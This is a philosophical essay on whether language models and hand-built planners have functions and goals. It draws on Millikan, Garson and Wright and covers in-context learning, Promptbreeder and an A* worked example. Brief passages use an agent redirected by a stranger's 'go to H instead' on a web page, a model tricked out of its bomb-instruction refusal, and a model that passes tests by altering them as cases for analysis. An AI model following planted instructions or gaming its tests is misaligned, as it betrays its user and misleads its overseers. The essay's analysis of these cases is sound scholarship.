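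The instruction may still have a function of its own. As Grindrod notes, Millikan holds that grammatical forms persist because of what they do for speakers and hearers, and that the function of the imperative is to make the hearer comply. The words "go to G" are therefore supposed to get whoever reads them to go to G. When a purely predictive model does not follow them, the instruction fails to perform its function, but the model has not failed at its own function of prediction.

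Grindrod doubts that later training could decide whether models have the kind of function that meaningful mental states require, because it is comparatively marginal and models get most of their ability from predictive training. This objection is not decisive, at least for goals. An etiologist asks which effects explain why the present weights survived, and a short later stage of training can change the answer, even after a long earlier one.

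One could also avoid the question by basing functions on people's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of its training. A user could then give even a purely predictive model the function of finding a route to G. Parts of the system have functions because of what they contribute, even if nobody knows about them. The Romans made concrete to withstand seawater without knowing about the mineral structures that made it durable, yet on this view forming those structures was a function of the minerals. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* likewise uses Millikan's terms but bases a language model's function on its designers' intentions.

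Intentions are less help when people disagree. Suppose an agent heading to G reads a web page on which a stranger has written "go to H instead". The stranger is trying to use the agent to reach H, so the proposal needs a rule about whose use counts. On Millikan's theory, the answer depends instead on the relation that training selected. If training rewarded following any instruction in the context, the stranger's words are an adaptor and the agent is supposed to go to H. If it rewarded following the user and treating web pages only as information, the agent is still supposed to go to G.

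In the latter case, the theory gives a surprising description of an agent that falls for the trick. Its plan to go to H is a defective product of a mechanism for serving the user, so the plan has the derived function of getting the agent to G, much as a brown pattern on a chameleon sitting on a green leaf is still supposed to hide the animal. Yet the agent is plainly heading for H. An etiologist might distinguish the process that makes plans from the process that carries them out. The second process takes the plan as its adaptor, so its adapted function is to get the agent to H. Roloff says Millikan's theory can account for such conflicts between functions. It is harder to see how the theory identifies one of these functions as the goal of the whole agent.

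Refusals show that "do what the prompt asks" was too simple a description of the trained relation. The prompts that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe include requests for instructions to build a bomb, and the workers rank the outputs by explicit norms. A model that learns from these rankings to refuse such requests has the adapted function of refusing them. If a user tricks it into helping, it fails to perform that function, even though it does what the user asked. A better description would be "give the response that the workers' norms favour for the prompt". For an ordinary request, this still gives the model the function of reaching G. For a request unlike any in training, the norms may not settle whether the model should help, and then it has no definite adapted function.

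The hardest case for this approach is a goal that the agent sets for itself and that serves no goal it was given. Suppose that the agent has an open path to G but writes that it will visit every corner of the grid first, although nobody asked for this and it doesn't help. If training rewarded exploration for its own sake, visiting the corners can have a derived function. Otherwise, the agent's sentence is probably a misfire of the mechanism that normally produces useful subgoals. The sentence's function is then to help the agent reach G, and it fails at this even if the agent visits every corner. That seems to be the wrong standard for a goal the agent set itself. People's intentions don't supply a better one, because nobody intended the detour.

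### Is the extension ad hoc?

Garson argues, in a 2019 book that Roloff discusses, that Millikan first denies direct functions to anything that doesn't reproduce and then uses derived functions to give such things functions after all. He finds this inelegant because the core theory should account for these functions by itself. Roloff replies that some mechanisms owe their survival to matching one thing to another, so nobody had to invent relational functions to rescue the theory. No one could tell the history of the chameleon's pigment mechanism, for example, in terms of a single colour. Saying that the mechanism should now produce green restates its relational function with the current background specified.

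Garson's own work with Papineau also counts against the charge. When a dog learns that a bell precedes food, connections form between neurons that fire together. This process doesn't retain some connections over others because of their effects, so Garson and Papineau derive the connections' functions from an evolved mechanism for learning associations. A theory that accepts differential retention still needs derived functions for cases like this.

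Garson also objects that derived functions can account for only a limited range of new representations. The bee can communicate new locations because its dance has several parts that vary independently, but no rearrangement of those parts could represent communism. Roloff uses the example of concept formation to argue that this is a limit of the bee's signals and not of derived functions. Even if Garson were right that novelty comes only from recombining parts, the limit would matter less for prompts, because a written language can combine its parts to describe almost any task. Roloff accepts a more serious limit, which is that an adapted function requires a relational function, and products can inherit a function only from a producer that has one.

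In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru makes a different complaint, that the theory gives two accounts of function instead of one. Direct functions come from a long history of selection, and derived functions from the recent activity of a mechanism. To test whether derived functions follow from direct ones, Capraru imagines someone who accepts that the chameleon's brain structures are for camouflage and that they have normally provided it by producing matching patterns. This person still denies that the present pattern has a function. The denial is implausible, but it doesn't seem to contradict what the person accepts, so derived functions appear to require a separate rule.

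Capraru considers the idea that evolution reproduces the match between skin and background, and that the match therefore has the function. But then the pattern itself would have no function, and the idea wouldn't cover a pen, which matches nothing in particular when it leaves the factory. Roloff replies that pens have ordinary, non-relational functions and that not all functions need to be relational. In Roloff's view, the common feature of proper functions is a history of selection, either the item's own or its producer's.

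Roloff's reply works better for adapted functions than for derived ones. An adapted function belongs to the same mechanism that has the relational function, so only our description changes. A derived function belongs to the mechanism's product, and Capraru's imagined denial concerns this transfer from mechanism to product. Capraru's objection therefore threatens the functions of the plan and of the sentence about the key more than it threatens the model's function of reaching G. An etiologist could accept the separate rule and defend it by its usefulness. Millikan presents the definition in two parts from the start and says that its ultimate defence lies in illustrations of its usefulness.

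### Drugs and the third clause

When an animal's behaviour brings an unexpected reward, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that produced the behaviour. Drugs such as cocaine and nicotine trigger dopamine release without the usual reward, and so strengthen whatever behaviour led to taking them. Garson and Papineau say it is natural to regard the resulting behaviour as having the function of obtaining the drug. They think this function comes directly from a "rogue" selection mechanism, an unintended by-product of the evolved learning system. They deny that it derives from the learning system itself, whose function is to produce behaviour that has led to biologically rewarding outcomes.

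Roloff thinks a derived function is available after all. The third clause requires only that production approximate the Normal case. Dopamine strengthens the connections here as it always does, and only the cause of its release is unusual. Roloff compares this to an intact coffee machine that fails to make coffee because it has no coffee in it. If the clause did not allow for departures from the Normal case, there could be no false beliefs on Millikan's theory. Mechanisms whose function is to produce true beliefs sometimes produce false ones, which still count as beliefs because they were produced in nearly the Normal way.

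This makes a good case that drug-seeking has some derived function, but it leaves open which one. A false belief is still supposed to be true. By the same reasoning, drug-seeking would still be supposed to bring real rewards, and it would fail even when it obtained the drug. Garson and Papineau want to say that it succeeds in that case. A model that learned during training to pass its tests by altering them would raise the same problem. Its habit could have the function of altering tests, because that earned the reward, or it could be a failed attempt at solving the tasks.

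Millikan does not define how close the approximation must be, and every application to prompts depends on this. An instruction in ordinary English to reach a new square is close to the cases in which training succeeded, but a string of apparently meaningless characters that happens to make the model walk to H is not. Instructions in a language that was rare in training, or hidden in a poem, fall between these two cases, and the third clause does not determine whether the resulting plans inherit any function.

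## In-context learning as a selection process

Every goal derived from an older function so far could be traced back to something that training supplied. But during a long task, the model's context records what the model tried and how each attempt turned out, and the model may then do more of what worked. If this is a kind of selection, some of the running model's goals have their own history, which began during the task and involved no change to the weights.

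### Functions without reproduction

Under most selected-effects theories, only things that belong to a line of copies, such as hearts and wings, have functions. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, removes this restriction by defining a trait's function as whatever it did that made it spread more, or last longer, than its rivals in a population. Things that never reproduce can therefore have functions through differential retention alone.

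Garson's main example comes from experiments in the 1960s in which Wiesel and Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the following months, most neurons in the visual cortex, which normally respond to both eyes, came to respond only to the good eye. The connections from the good eye must have driven out the others. Disuse alone cannot explain the change, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both. Connections between neurons don't reproduce, but those from the good eye survived because they carried visual information, so carrying it is their function.

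Garson argues for the theory by comparing it with the traditional one, which philosophers accept because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait exists by citing its effects, and allows for malfunction. His theory, which accepts retention without copying, does all this equally well, so he sees no reason to require copying. Garson concedes that the argument has no force against someone who accepts the traditional theory for other reasons, such as its match with the way evolutionary biologists talk.

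Trial-and-error learning also fits the theory. In a later defence, Garson describes an infant who learns that a piercing cry is more likely to bring its father than a softer one. One disposition outlasts another because of its effects, and the theory doesn't require each cry to be a copy of the last. Garson and Papineau can use this to explain how a mind can represent something its ancestors never met. A goal square that never appeared in training poses much the same problem.

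However, Garson does not think that all learning is selection. An animal can learn by imitating another without any selection. Selection is also absent when connections merely form between neurons that fire together, as in the dog that learned to link a bell with food. Garson also intends the theory for biological functions, so applying it to language models extends it, although the parity argument doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

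### What counts as a population?

Many things outlast others without having functions. Hard rocks on a beach withstand the waves longer than soft ones because they are hard, but a hard rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson answers that selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Rocks scattered on a beach are not a population in this sense, because the erosion of one does not affect the erosion of the others.

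Critics then changed the example, beginning with Neander, who imagined a pile of rocks in which the waves make the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson drew on an idea from John Matthewson to reply that each member of a population must interact with many others, whereas a rock in a pile affects only its neighbours. Schulte answered with a rockfall and Conley with a rock tumbler, where any rock can strike any other. Garson now accepts that the extra condition does not exclude these cases.

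Conley concludes that the mistake was to abandon reproduction, and that derived functions can cover the brain's connections. Garson points out that the traditional theory has the same problem. Kenneth Schaffner described a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, and nobody thinks this makes smoothness a function of the bearings. Bourrat objects that biologists use the word "population" in several senses and that Garson has picked one arbitrarily. Garson replies that functions should not depend on anyone's interests, so a population should be defined by interactions rather than by a region on a map, which depends on where an investigator draws the boundary.

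Two other papers point to the same weakness. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023) finds no workable notion of a population that excludes rocks, and argues that functions based on persistence are marginal at best because they explain how one individual lasted longer, not how a trait spread. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the problem for living things, which could acquire functions too easily by competing with other species.

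The probabilities of a language model's options at a given step add up to 1, so the model cannot become more likely to take one action without becoming less likely to take another. This makes the options seem a better population than the rocks, but the trade-off is partly arithmetic. The probabilities in a weather forecast also add up to 1, and rain doesn't compete with sunshine. An etiologist therefore has to identify a process, beyond this arithmetic, in which the success of one option makes the model less likely to take the others.

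### Transient functions

*The Vector Grounding Problem* offers such a process. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main claim is that a language model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about it and have a history of selection for carrying it. In the first version, from 2023, they argued that the context can supply some of that history.

Coelho Mollo and Millière took in-context learning to be functionally equivalent to a form of gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, and so to be genuine learning. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, whereas in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. If learning can give a model functions, then in-context learning can too. These functions would be temporary, because what the model learns from a context does not outlast its use of that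 context.

Their example is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick. The prompt pairs several colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, then asks for the amounts in another colour, such as cyan. The right answer depends on what cyan looks like, so the model can get it wrong. On this view, the examples in the prompt give the model a task it can succeed or fail at, even though it was never set that task in training.

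The argument has a smaller role in a later version of the paper, which replies to Grindrod's 2024 objection about fine-tuning. There, Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to support the claim that text prediction alone can give a model functions that concern the world. Training on varied text teaches the model how to learn, and the model then applies this ability to new tasks as it reads them. They also treat the comparison with gradient descent more cautiously, as one prominent theory among several. The final paper appeared in February 2026. In their post about it, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they rely mainly on fine-tuning and more tentatively on text prediction, and they don't mention in-context learning.

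### How reading can resemble gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could carry out gradient descent without changing its weights. Suppose that the context contains pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i), followed by a new number x_q whose partner the model has to predict. One solution is to fit a line y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

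w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction w x_q is therefore

η Σ y_i (x_i x_q)

A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different parts of its context. Attention compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and uses the results to weight the "values" there. If the query is x_q, the keys are the x_i and the values are η y_i, the output is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

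For example, let the pairs be (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the line y = 2x, and let the new number be 3. With η = 0.1, gradient descent sets w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer multiplies the query by each key, which gives 3 and 6, and computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. A second layer can then repeat the process on the remaining errors, which are 1 and 2. This has the same effect as raising w to 1.5, so the prediction rises to 4.5, closer to the right answer of 6. When the researchers trained small transformers on problems like this, the networks learned much the same computation.

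In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to language models. They rewrote attention in a similar simplified form, in which the examples act like a temporary addition to the weights. They reported that GPT models given examples in context behaved much like the same models fine-tuned on those examples.

Later tests on language models were less favourable. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model that had not been trained specially for such problems. The order of the examples affected the two differently, and they changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The paper concluded that their equivalence was still an open hypothesis. *In-Context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch and colleagues,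 2023) found that the earlier evidence was flawed, because even untrained networks, which cannot learn from their context, had similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones.

More recent research has described what examples do to a model without assuming that it performs gradient descent. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) found that as examples accumulate in the context of Llama-3.1-8B, its internal representations of familiar concepts rearrange to mirror the structure of the new task. So the context can change a model's internal states in an orderly way, but this doesn't show that error correction produces the change. A transformer can perform gradient descent on examples, but the evidence does not establish that large language models generally do so.

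The equivalence would also support only a limited conclusion about functions. In the construction, w starts at 0, so the first layer only adds up answers already in the text. Later layers do correct an intermediate estimate, much as AlexNet's training corrected its answers. An etiologist who thinks AlexNet's training gave it functions could say the same about these layers, if real models have them. But the model has not yet acted, so none of its actions can have persisted because of their effects.

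### An instruction, an example and a reward

A simple case shows what the context would have to contain for a model's own actions to be selected effects. A model must repeatedly press either a left or a right button, and is initially equally likely to press either. An instruction to press right might immediately raise the probability of pressing right to 0.99. The model has not pressed anything yet, so no effect of pressing right can explain the change.

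To compare examples with rewards using easy arithmetic, suppose the model behaves as if it drew a ticket from a box before each press. The box starts with one ticket for left and one for right. If the context shows somebody else pressing right three times, and each example adds a ticket for right, the box holds four tickets for right and one for left, so the probability of pressing right rises to 0.80.

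Now suppose the context records the model's own presses and the points they earn, and the model adds a ticket for a button only when pressing it earns a point. The table shows the same five presses under two arrangements, one in which only the right button earns points and one in which only the left button does.

| Press | Points if right pays | Probability of right next | Points if left pays | Probability of right next |
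|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Right | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Right | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Right | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 |

After five presses, the model that learns by trial and error presses right with probability 0.80 if the right button gives the reward, the same as the model that read three examples. If the left button gives the reward, the same five presses bring the probability down to 0.25. Swapping the buttons doesn't affect the other two models. The model with the instruction still presses right with probability 0.99, and the model with the examples still does so with probability 0.80. So only the model that learns by trial and error presses right because of what happened when it pressed right before.

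The person in the examples may have learned to press right because it was rewarded. That history helps explain why the examples are in the context, but the model would copy a useless press just as readily. Garson says this kind of learning, by imitation, need not involve selection.

On the generalized theory, the disposition to press right can now have the function of earning points. If somebody disconnects the right button and the model still presses it, the model fails. The population is easier to identify than it was with the rocks, because earning points from one button makes the model less likely to press the other. Still, pressing a button doesn't change the choice the model faces next, so this learning would not satisfy Butlin's conditions for agency. A model that wandered through a grid and found points in one cell would come closer, because each move determines which moves are possible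 afterwards.

Whether the context contains a selection history for going to the marked square, G, depends on how G entered the context. If a user types "go to G", an etiologist still has to derive the goal from training. A record of another program's walks supplies examples but not a selection history, even if it includes the rewards. The context can contain such a history only if the model itself has tried different routes and has returned to G because of what it found there.

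That history might also conflict with training. Suppose training selected against pressing unfamiliar buttons, but the points in the context now favour pressing one. The model would then have contrary functions from two selection processes. Fagerberg objects that the generalized theory allows such conflicts. Garson agrees that it does but considers this an interesting consequence, and adds that the traditional theory allows them too. For example, natural selection can favour sexual aggression in individual water striders while selecting against it in groups.

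### A forged record

A false record of the five presses, typed into a fresh context, puts the model in the same internal state as a true record with the same wording. The model then presses right with the same probability, although it has never pressed a button before. But if functions depend on history, only the model with the true record has acquired a function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar conclusion about a case they call Swamp LLM, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It behaves like the trained model, but they say it has no functions and that there is no principled way to count some of its outputs as successes. A brief period of further training would begin to give it functions.

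That coincidence will never happen, whereas anyone can forge a record in a minute. Whether the record is real or forged helps explain how the text got there, but not the model's next press, because the model has access only to the text. An etiologist can still insist that the forgery makes a difference, as a forged banknote differs from a real one however good the copy. A connection in a kitten's brain is unlike the record because the history of competition left the physical connection that now carries the signal, and nobody can substitute a false account of that history.

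### Do language models learn from rewards in their context?

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the button task, in which a model chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of reward. In most set-ups, the models did not try the options thoroughly enough to find the best one reliably. The only satisfactory set-up used GPT-4, asked it to reason in writing, and replaced the raw record with a summary of past results for each option. With the summary, the model no longer had to add up the results itself, which is part of the learner's work.

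In *Reward Is Enough*, Song and colleagues (2025) obtained better results on more complicated tasks. They had a model attempt a task, gave the attempt a numerical score, and asked the model to try again with all its earlier attempts and scores in the context. Its answers improved as this record grew, in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. In some experiments the model scored its own attempts, and its answers still improved.

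Improvement alone doesn't show that the model retained behaviour because of its effects. A longer record also contains more examples, and the model might copy the most frequent or most recent attempts. The two-button case suggests testing this by exchanging the attempts' scores while keeping the attempts the same. If the model then favours different attempts, it is selecting them by score, and if it doesn't, it is using the record only as a set of examples.

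A capable model can also find the right action without selection. If it presses left and gets no reward, and it knows that one of the two buttons gives a reward, it can work out that it should press right. It has never pressed right before, so the earlier effects of doing so cannot explain the action. The same is true of the model in *From Memories to Maps* that reached its goal by a shortcut instead of repeating the path in its context. Earlier rewards may explain why a model returns to a place, but not why it takes a new route there. So the better a model reasons about the consequences of its actions, the less of its behaviour in-context selection can explain.

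### Prompts that survive because they work

Sometimes the selection acts on the prompt itself. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando et al., 2023) started with a population of prompts and measured how well a language model solved problems with each. It repeatedly picked two prompts, compared their scores, and replaced the worse one with an altered copy of the better one. A language model made the alterations, so the prompts could change in ways that no person had planned.

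Even under the traditional selected-effects theory, these prompts can have functions, because the survivors descend from copies that did well. The population is also well defined, since it has a fixed number of places and one prompt can spread only by taking a place from another. If a line such as "check each step before going on" persists because it raises the score, then the line's function is to raise the score by making the model check its steps.

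However, the prompt's function need not match its stated goal. An evolved prompt might begin "your aim is to impress a panel of mathematicians" and survive because those words make the model careful with arithmetic. The line's function would then be to produce correct sums, which it would do whether or not the model ever impressed anyone. So selection among prompts can explain why the model receives a certain goal even if the prompt's function isn't to achieve that goal.

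Memory files and saved skills are less uniform. An agent with room for only 20 notes has to discard one to keep another, so notes that helped in earlier tasks can survive at the expense of notes that didn't. If an agent instead saves every piece of code that passes a test, each piece persists because it worked, but saving one doesn't reduce another's chance of being kept. By Garson's standard, this collection resembles the rocks on the beach more than the connections in the kitten's brain, even though the code is clearly useful.

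In these cases the history is spread over several components, including the weights, the notes and the program that selects which notes to keep. In their post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the base model, a planning module or the temporary state of the whole system. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. A note can therefore have a function that the model reading it lacks, and it takes a further argument to show that the note's function gives the agent a goal.

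### Human raters and the world

Some critics doubt that selection in language models concerns the world at all. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, an ICML 2026 paper, concludes that the internal states of a model trained only on text prediction represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then directs those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of the model's answers. If the people judging the answers all shared a false belief, a model that agreed with them would be doing what fine-tuning had selected it to do. The paper doesn't infer that models are incompetent, since it holds that understanding, at least, does not require internal states directed at the world.

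*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2023) compares language models with frogs. Frogs whose fly detectors responded to shadows went hungry, so over many generations the frogs with reliable detectors survived. Selection in language models favours adequate language, and Cojocariu argues that this language's connection with the world is borrowed from the human raters, who have encountered the things the words describe. Cojocariu considers this objection even stronger against in-context learning, which takes place more clearly within language than training does.

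The objection works well against the colour experiment, where the model reads colour words and numbers and produces more numbers, and people supply both the examples and the standard for judging the answer. It is weaker when an agent acts and its context records the result. If the agent edits a program and the program crashes, the agent reads an error message, but that message was produced by what the program did and doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes the models it discusses as text-bound, with no direct contact with the world through perception or action. An agent that can run programs or move a robot is not text-bound in this way, even if it receives every result as text.

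It can still be unclear which result the agent's behaviour is for. Suppose the display in the two-button task breaks and reports a point whenever the model presses right, although the button no longer earns anything, and the model keeps pressing right. Pressing right could be for earning points, in which case it now fails, or for making the number 1 appear in the context, in which case it still succeeds. Only the number ever influenced the model's later presses, but until the display broke, the number appeared because the model had earned a point. The frog presents the same difficulty. Its ancestors' detectors responded to small dark moving things, and fed the frogs because most of those things were flies. An etiologist who can explain why the frog's detector is for flies can explain in the same way why pressing right is for earning points.

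## Hand-built planners and choice by predicted outcome

If a model works out which button to press before it has ever pressed that button, it is acting on a predicted outcome rather than a past one. A hand-built planner makes all its choices this way. Nobody trained it, so an unnoticed training history can't explain its choices.

The route planner described earlier uses A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. They developed it as part of a project to build Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own actions.

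### A* on a small grid

In this grid, dots are open cells and # marks a wall.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6
1    .  .  .  .  #  .
2    H  .  A  .  #  G
3    .  .  .  .  .  .
```

With the column given first, A is at (3,2) and the target G is at (6,2). The program keeps a list of cells it has found a path to but not yet examined. Each cell has a total f, which is the number of steps taken to reach it (g) plus its Manhattan distance to the target (h). On each turn, the program takes the cell with the lowest f from the list and adds that cell's open neighbours. This version breaks ties by choosing the cell with the lower h, then the cell nearer the top.

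| Turn | Cell examined | g | h | f | Cells added, with their totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,2), A | 0 | 3 | 3 | (4,2): 3; (2,2), (3,1) and (3,3): 5 each |
| 2 | (4,2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (4,1) and (4,3): 5 each |
| 3 | (4,1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | None |
| 4 | (4,3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | (5,3): 5 |
| 5 | (5,3) | 3 | 2 | 5 | (6,3): 5 |
| 6 | (6,3) | 4 | 1 | 5 | (6,2), G: 5 |
| 7 | (6,2), G | 5 | 0 | 5 | The search ends |

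The estimate at A ignores the wall, so the search first goes straight towards G. The wall blocks it, so it tries a dead end at the top and then goes round the bottom. The program has recorded how it reached each cell, so it can recover the route: right, down, right, right, up. No shorter route exists, because the Manhattan distance never overestimates the steps remaining and every cell still on the list has a total of at least 5.

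If the target changes from (6,2) to (1,2), the cell marked H, and everything else stays the same, the first-turn total for the cell to the right of A rises from 3 to 4, and the total for the cell to the left falls from 5 to 2. The same code now examines the cell on the left, then H, and returns the route left, left, in the opposite direction from before.

A* by itself only returns a list of cells. Something has to follow that route to produce any behaviour, so suppose the program controls a small wheeled robot.

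### Wright's two formulas

Larry Wright analysed functions and goal-directed behaviour separately, and Trusted (1987) quotes both formulas in *Inquiry and Understanding*. On Wright's formula for functions, the function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

On the formula for goal-directed behaviour, from Wright's 1976 book, S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

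- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Here "because" means "is brought about by the fact that". Koons (1998) attributes this analysis of goals to Wright and to Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour*.

The leaking gas hose is a counterexample to the formula for functions. The leak persists because it poisons anyone who tries to fix it, so the formula implies, absurdly, that poisoning people is the leak's function. In a similar case from Godfrey-Smith, a small rock stays in place because it holds up a larger one. Many etiologists have responded by requiring a more specific history, such as natural selection.

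Wright's formula for goals also needs tightening. Gas escaping from the hose tends to poison repairers, and it keeps escaping because it poisons them. If leaking counts as something the hose does, the formula implies that the hose leaks in order to poison people. One way to exclude this case without requiring a longer history is to look at how the behaviour comes about. The robot's program compares routes by where they lead, but nothing in the hose compares leaking with an alternative.

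*For a science of layered mechanisms* similarly distinguishes the functions that selection gives to human conduct from the internal goals that regulate a person's actions. Someone who accepts this distinction can require a selection history for functions without requiring one for goals.

### A selection process lasting milliseconds

The robot at A moves right because its program has computed a five-step route to G that begins that way and has found no shorter one. This explanation mentions a future outcome. Capraru describes why teleology has worried philosophers who want to explain it in natural terms: if goals explain means, the future seems to cause the past, and if the goal is never reached, something that never exists seems to be a cause. The planner raises neither problem. The causes of its move are a stored pair of numbers and a calculation, which exist before the robot moves, whether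 or not it ever reaches G.

The search also resembles selection. The partial routes on the list are candidates with different totals, and the program extends the most promising ones and sets aside the others. It therefore chooses the final route because of where that route leads. On a grid this small, the search takes a few milliseconds at most.

Butlin accepts part of this argument, agreeing that a robot programmed to move efficiently through a specific maze would produce instrumental outputs without learning. Butlin still denies that planners are agents, because his definition of agency concerns where a system's dispositions came from, whereas Wright's formula for goals concerns only why a behaviour occurs.

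An etiologist can object that the planner's choice of a route isn't really selection. In evolution and reinforcement learning, a trait or tendency survives because of what earlier instances of it did. But it may be that no robot has ever travelled from A to G, and the rejected routes never affected the robot's position. This is a good reason to deny that the chosen route has a selected effect, but a weaker reason to deny that the robot has a goal. Wright's formula requires only that a move tends to lead to G, which can be true before anyone has made the move.

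It is harder to tell whether the planner's move happens because it tends to lead to G. If the robot's sensors produced the map, this tendency causes the move indirectly, because the real layout of the walls shaped the map and the map shaped the calculation. If the programmer instead guessed the layout and happened to be right, the robot's moves would still tend to lead to G, but that tendency would not be among their causes. Taken literally, Wright's formula then implies that the robot with the sensors moves for the sake of G and the robot with the guessed map does not, although their programs perform the same calculation.

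People can also be right by luck about what their actions will achieve. Nissen, in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983), denies that intentional human action ever occurs because of its consequences in Wright's sense. If Nissen is right, choice by predicted outcome is a different basis for goals, not a special case of Wright's formula.

### When the map is wrong

Suppose cell (5,3) contains a pit that isn't on the map. The robot moves right, down and right, and falls in. Its last move tended to put it in the pit and did not tend to bring it to G, so by Wright's formula the move was not for the sake of G. It wasn't for the sake of the pit either, since the pit had no influence on the robot's choice. So under the formula the move had no goal, although the robot was plainly on its way to G.

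Impossible goals cause a similar problem, and Nissen argues that Wright's analysis cannot account for some of the behaviour directed at them. If walls enclose G completely and the map shows them, A* examines every cell it can reach and returns no route. If the map omits one of those walls, the robot sets out, even though none of its moves can tend to bring about its arrival at G.

A defender of Wright could say that the tendency belongs to a kind of behaviour rather than to a single move. Moves that come out best in a search like this one usually lead to the target, and the move into the pit was an unlucky exception. But their general success explains why programmers use A*, not why this robot turned right. The defence therefore reintroduces a history, that of the method.

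It seems better to replace the tendency in the formula with a prediction, so that S does B for the sake of G if B occurs because S has computed that B would lead to G. This version handles the pit, the lucky map and the missing wall correctly. It also requires us to explain what makes a calculation *about* G and not just about the numbers 6 and 2. In the robot, the map and the wheels systematically connect the numbers to a place. An etiologist may insist that only a history can make this connection a representation. Even then, the history needed would concern how the robot uses coordinates in general, and it need not include an earlier journey to G.

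Some planners can correct their maps. They treat unexplored cells as open, set off along the best route and search again when they meet an obstacle. The actual effects of their moves then influence later choices by changing the map, while the target stays the same. A robot with such a planner learns what its moves lead to, much as R-Max does, so Butlin might have to say that it becomes an agent once it has found its first wall, even though it was already heading for G by the same kind of search.

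The program selects a route by whether it leads to G, but it doesn't select G, so no version of the search explains why G is the target. This isn't unique to planners, since DQN's training didn't select its reward either. If every target had to be selected before a system could pursue it, selecting it would require another standard, which would also have to be selected, and so on without end. The revised formula can therefore specify what the robot's moves are for without explaining why the robot has this target and not another.

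### A table of the planner's moves

Suppose an engineer runs the planner from every open cell to G and stores the first move of each route in a table. The grid has 16 open cells, so the table needs 15 entries for G, or 240 to cover every choice of target. A robot that uses the table follows the same routes as the planner, but at A it moves right only because the entry for A is "right". It doesn't compare routes or predict where they lead.

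If somebody moves a wall and updates the planner's map, the planner finds a new route and the table doesn't. A table covering every arrangement of walls in a grid of this size, with every start and target, would remove this difference. It would need about 20 million entries, which a phone could store easily.

Bennett's analysis of goals in *Cognitive ethology* starts from what a system reliably does. An animal has eating as its goal if, within its physical abilities, it reliably does whatever would lead to its eating. For example, it kills when killing would lead to food and climbs when climbing would. The planner and the large table both fit this pattern if the map is accurate, so they can be distinguished only by how they produce their moves.

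Psychologists make a comparable distinction between habitual and goal-directed actions. According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, an action is goal-directed only if the agent shows that it knows what its actions bring about in its current situation and uses representations of desired outcomes to select and regulate its behaviour. The planner does something like this in a very simple form. The table resembles a habit, because it maps each situation directly to a move.

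We can still say that the table's moves are for reaching G, because the planner earlier chose each entry by where it led. If someone had filled in the table by rolling dice and happened to get the same entries, the robot would make the same moves, but no comparison of outcomes would explain them. So an etiologist is right that whether the table's moves have a goal depends on where its entries came from. The planner is different because it compares outcomes each time it searches.

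Butlin says that talk of instrumental value would be merely an "interpretative gloss" when applied to the network trained to copy a reinforcement learner. The same applies to the table if only the way the engineer transferred the moves matters. An etiologist with a less strict standard could also count the planner's earlier comparisons as part of the table's history.

### What the programmer's purpose adds

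The programmer's purpose explains why the planner exists and why it looks for short routes, but it doesn't determine the planner's specific goal. A user may type in a target years later, in a building the programmer has never heard of. At most, the programmer intended the robot to go wherever its user specified.

The user's purpose is more specific, but it can differ from the target. Suppose the user wants the robot at G but mistypes the coordinates as (6,3). The robot goes to (6,3) and stops, because those are the coordinates entered. The user's purpose explains why the entry was a mistake, but not where the robot went.

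Capraru connects the functions of artefacts with the ends of their makers. On this theory, a thing's function depends on a history that makes it subject to a standard of producing some effect and thereby contributing to its originators' "homestates". These are states that a system tends to reach by adjusting to its circumstances, as a homing pigeon tends to get home. The search program's function would then be to help people get robots where they want them, which is sensible. The user could perhaps be treated as the originator of the typed entry, which would give that entry a function as well.

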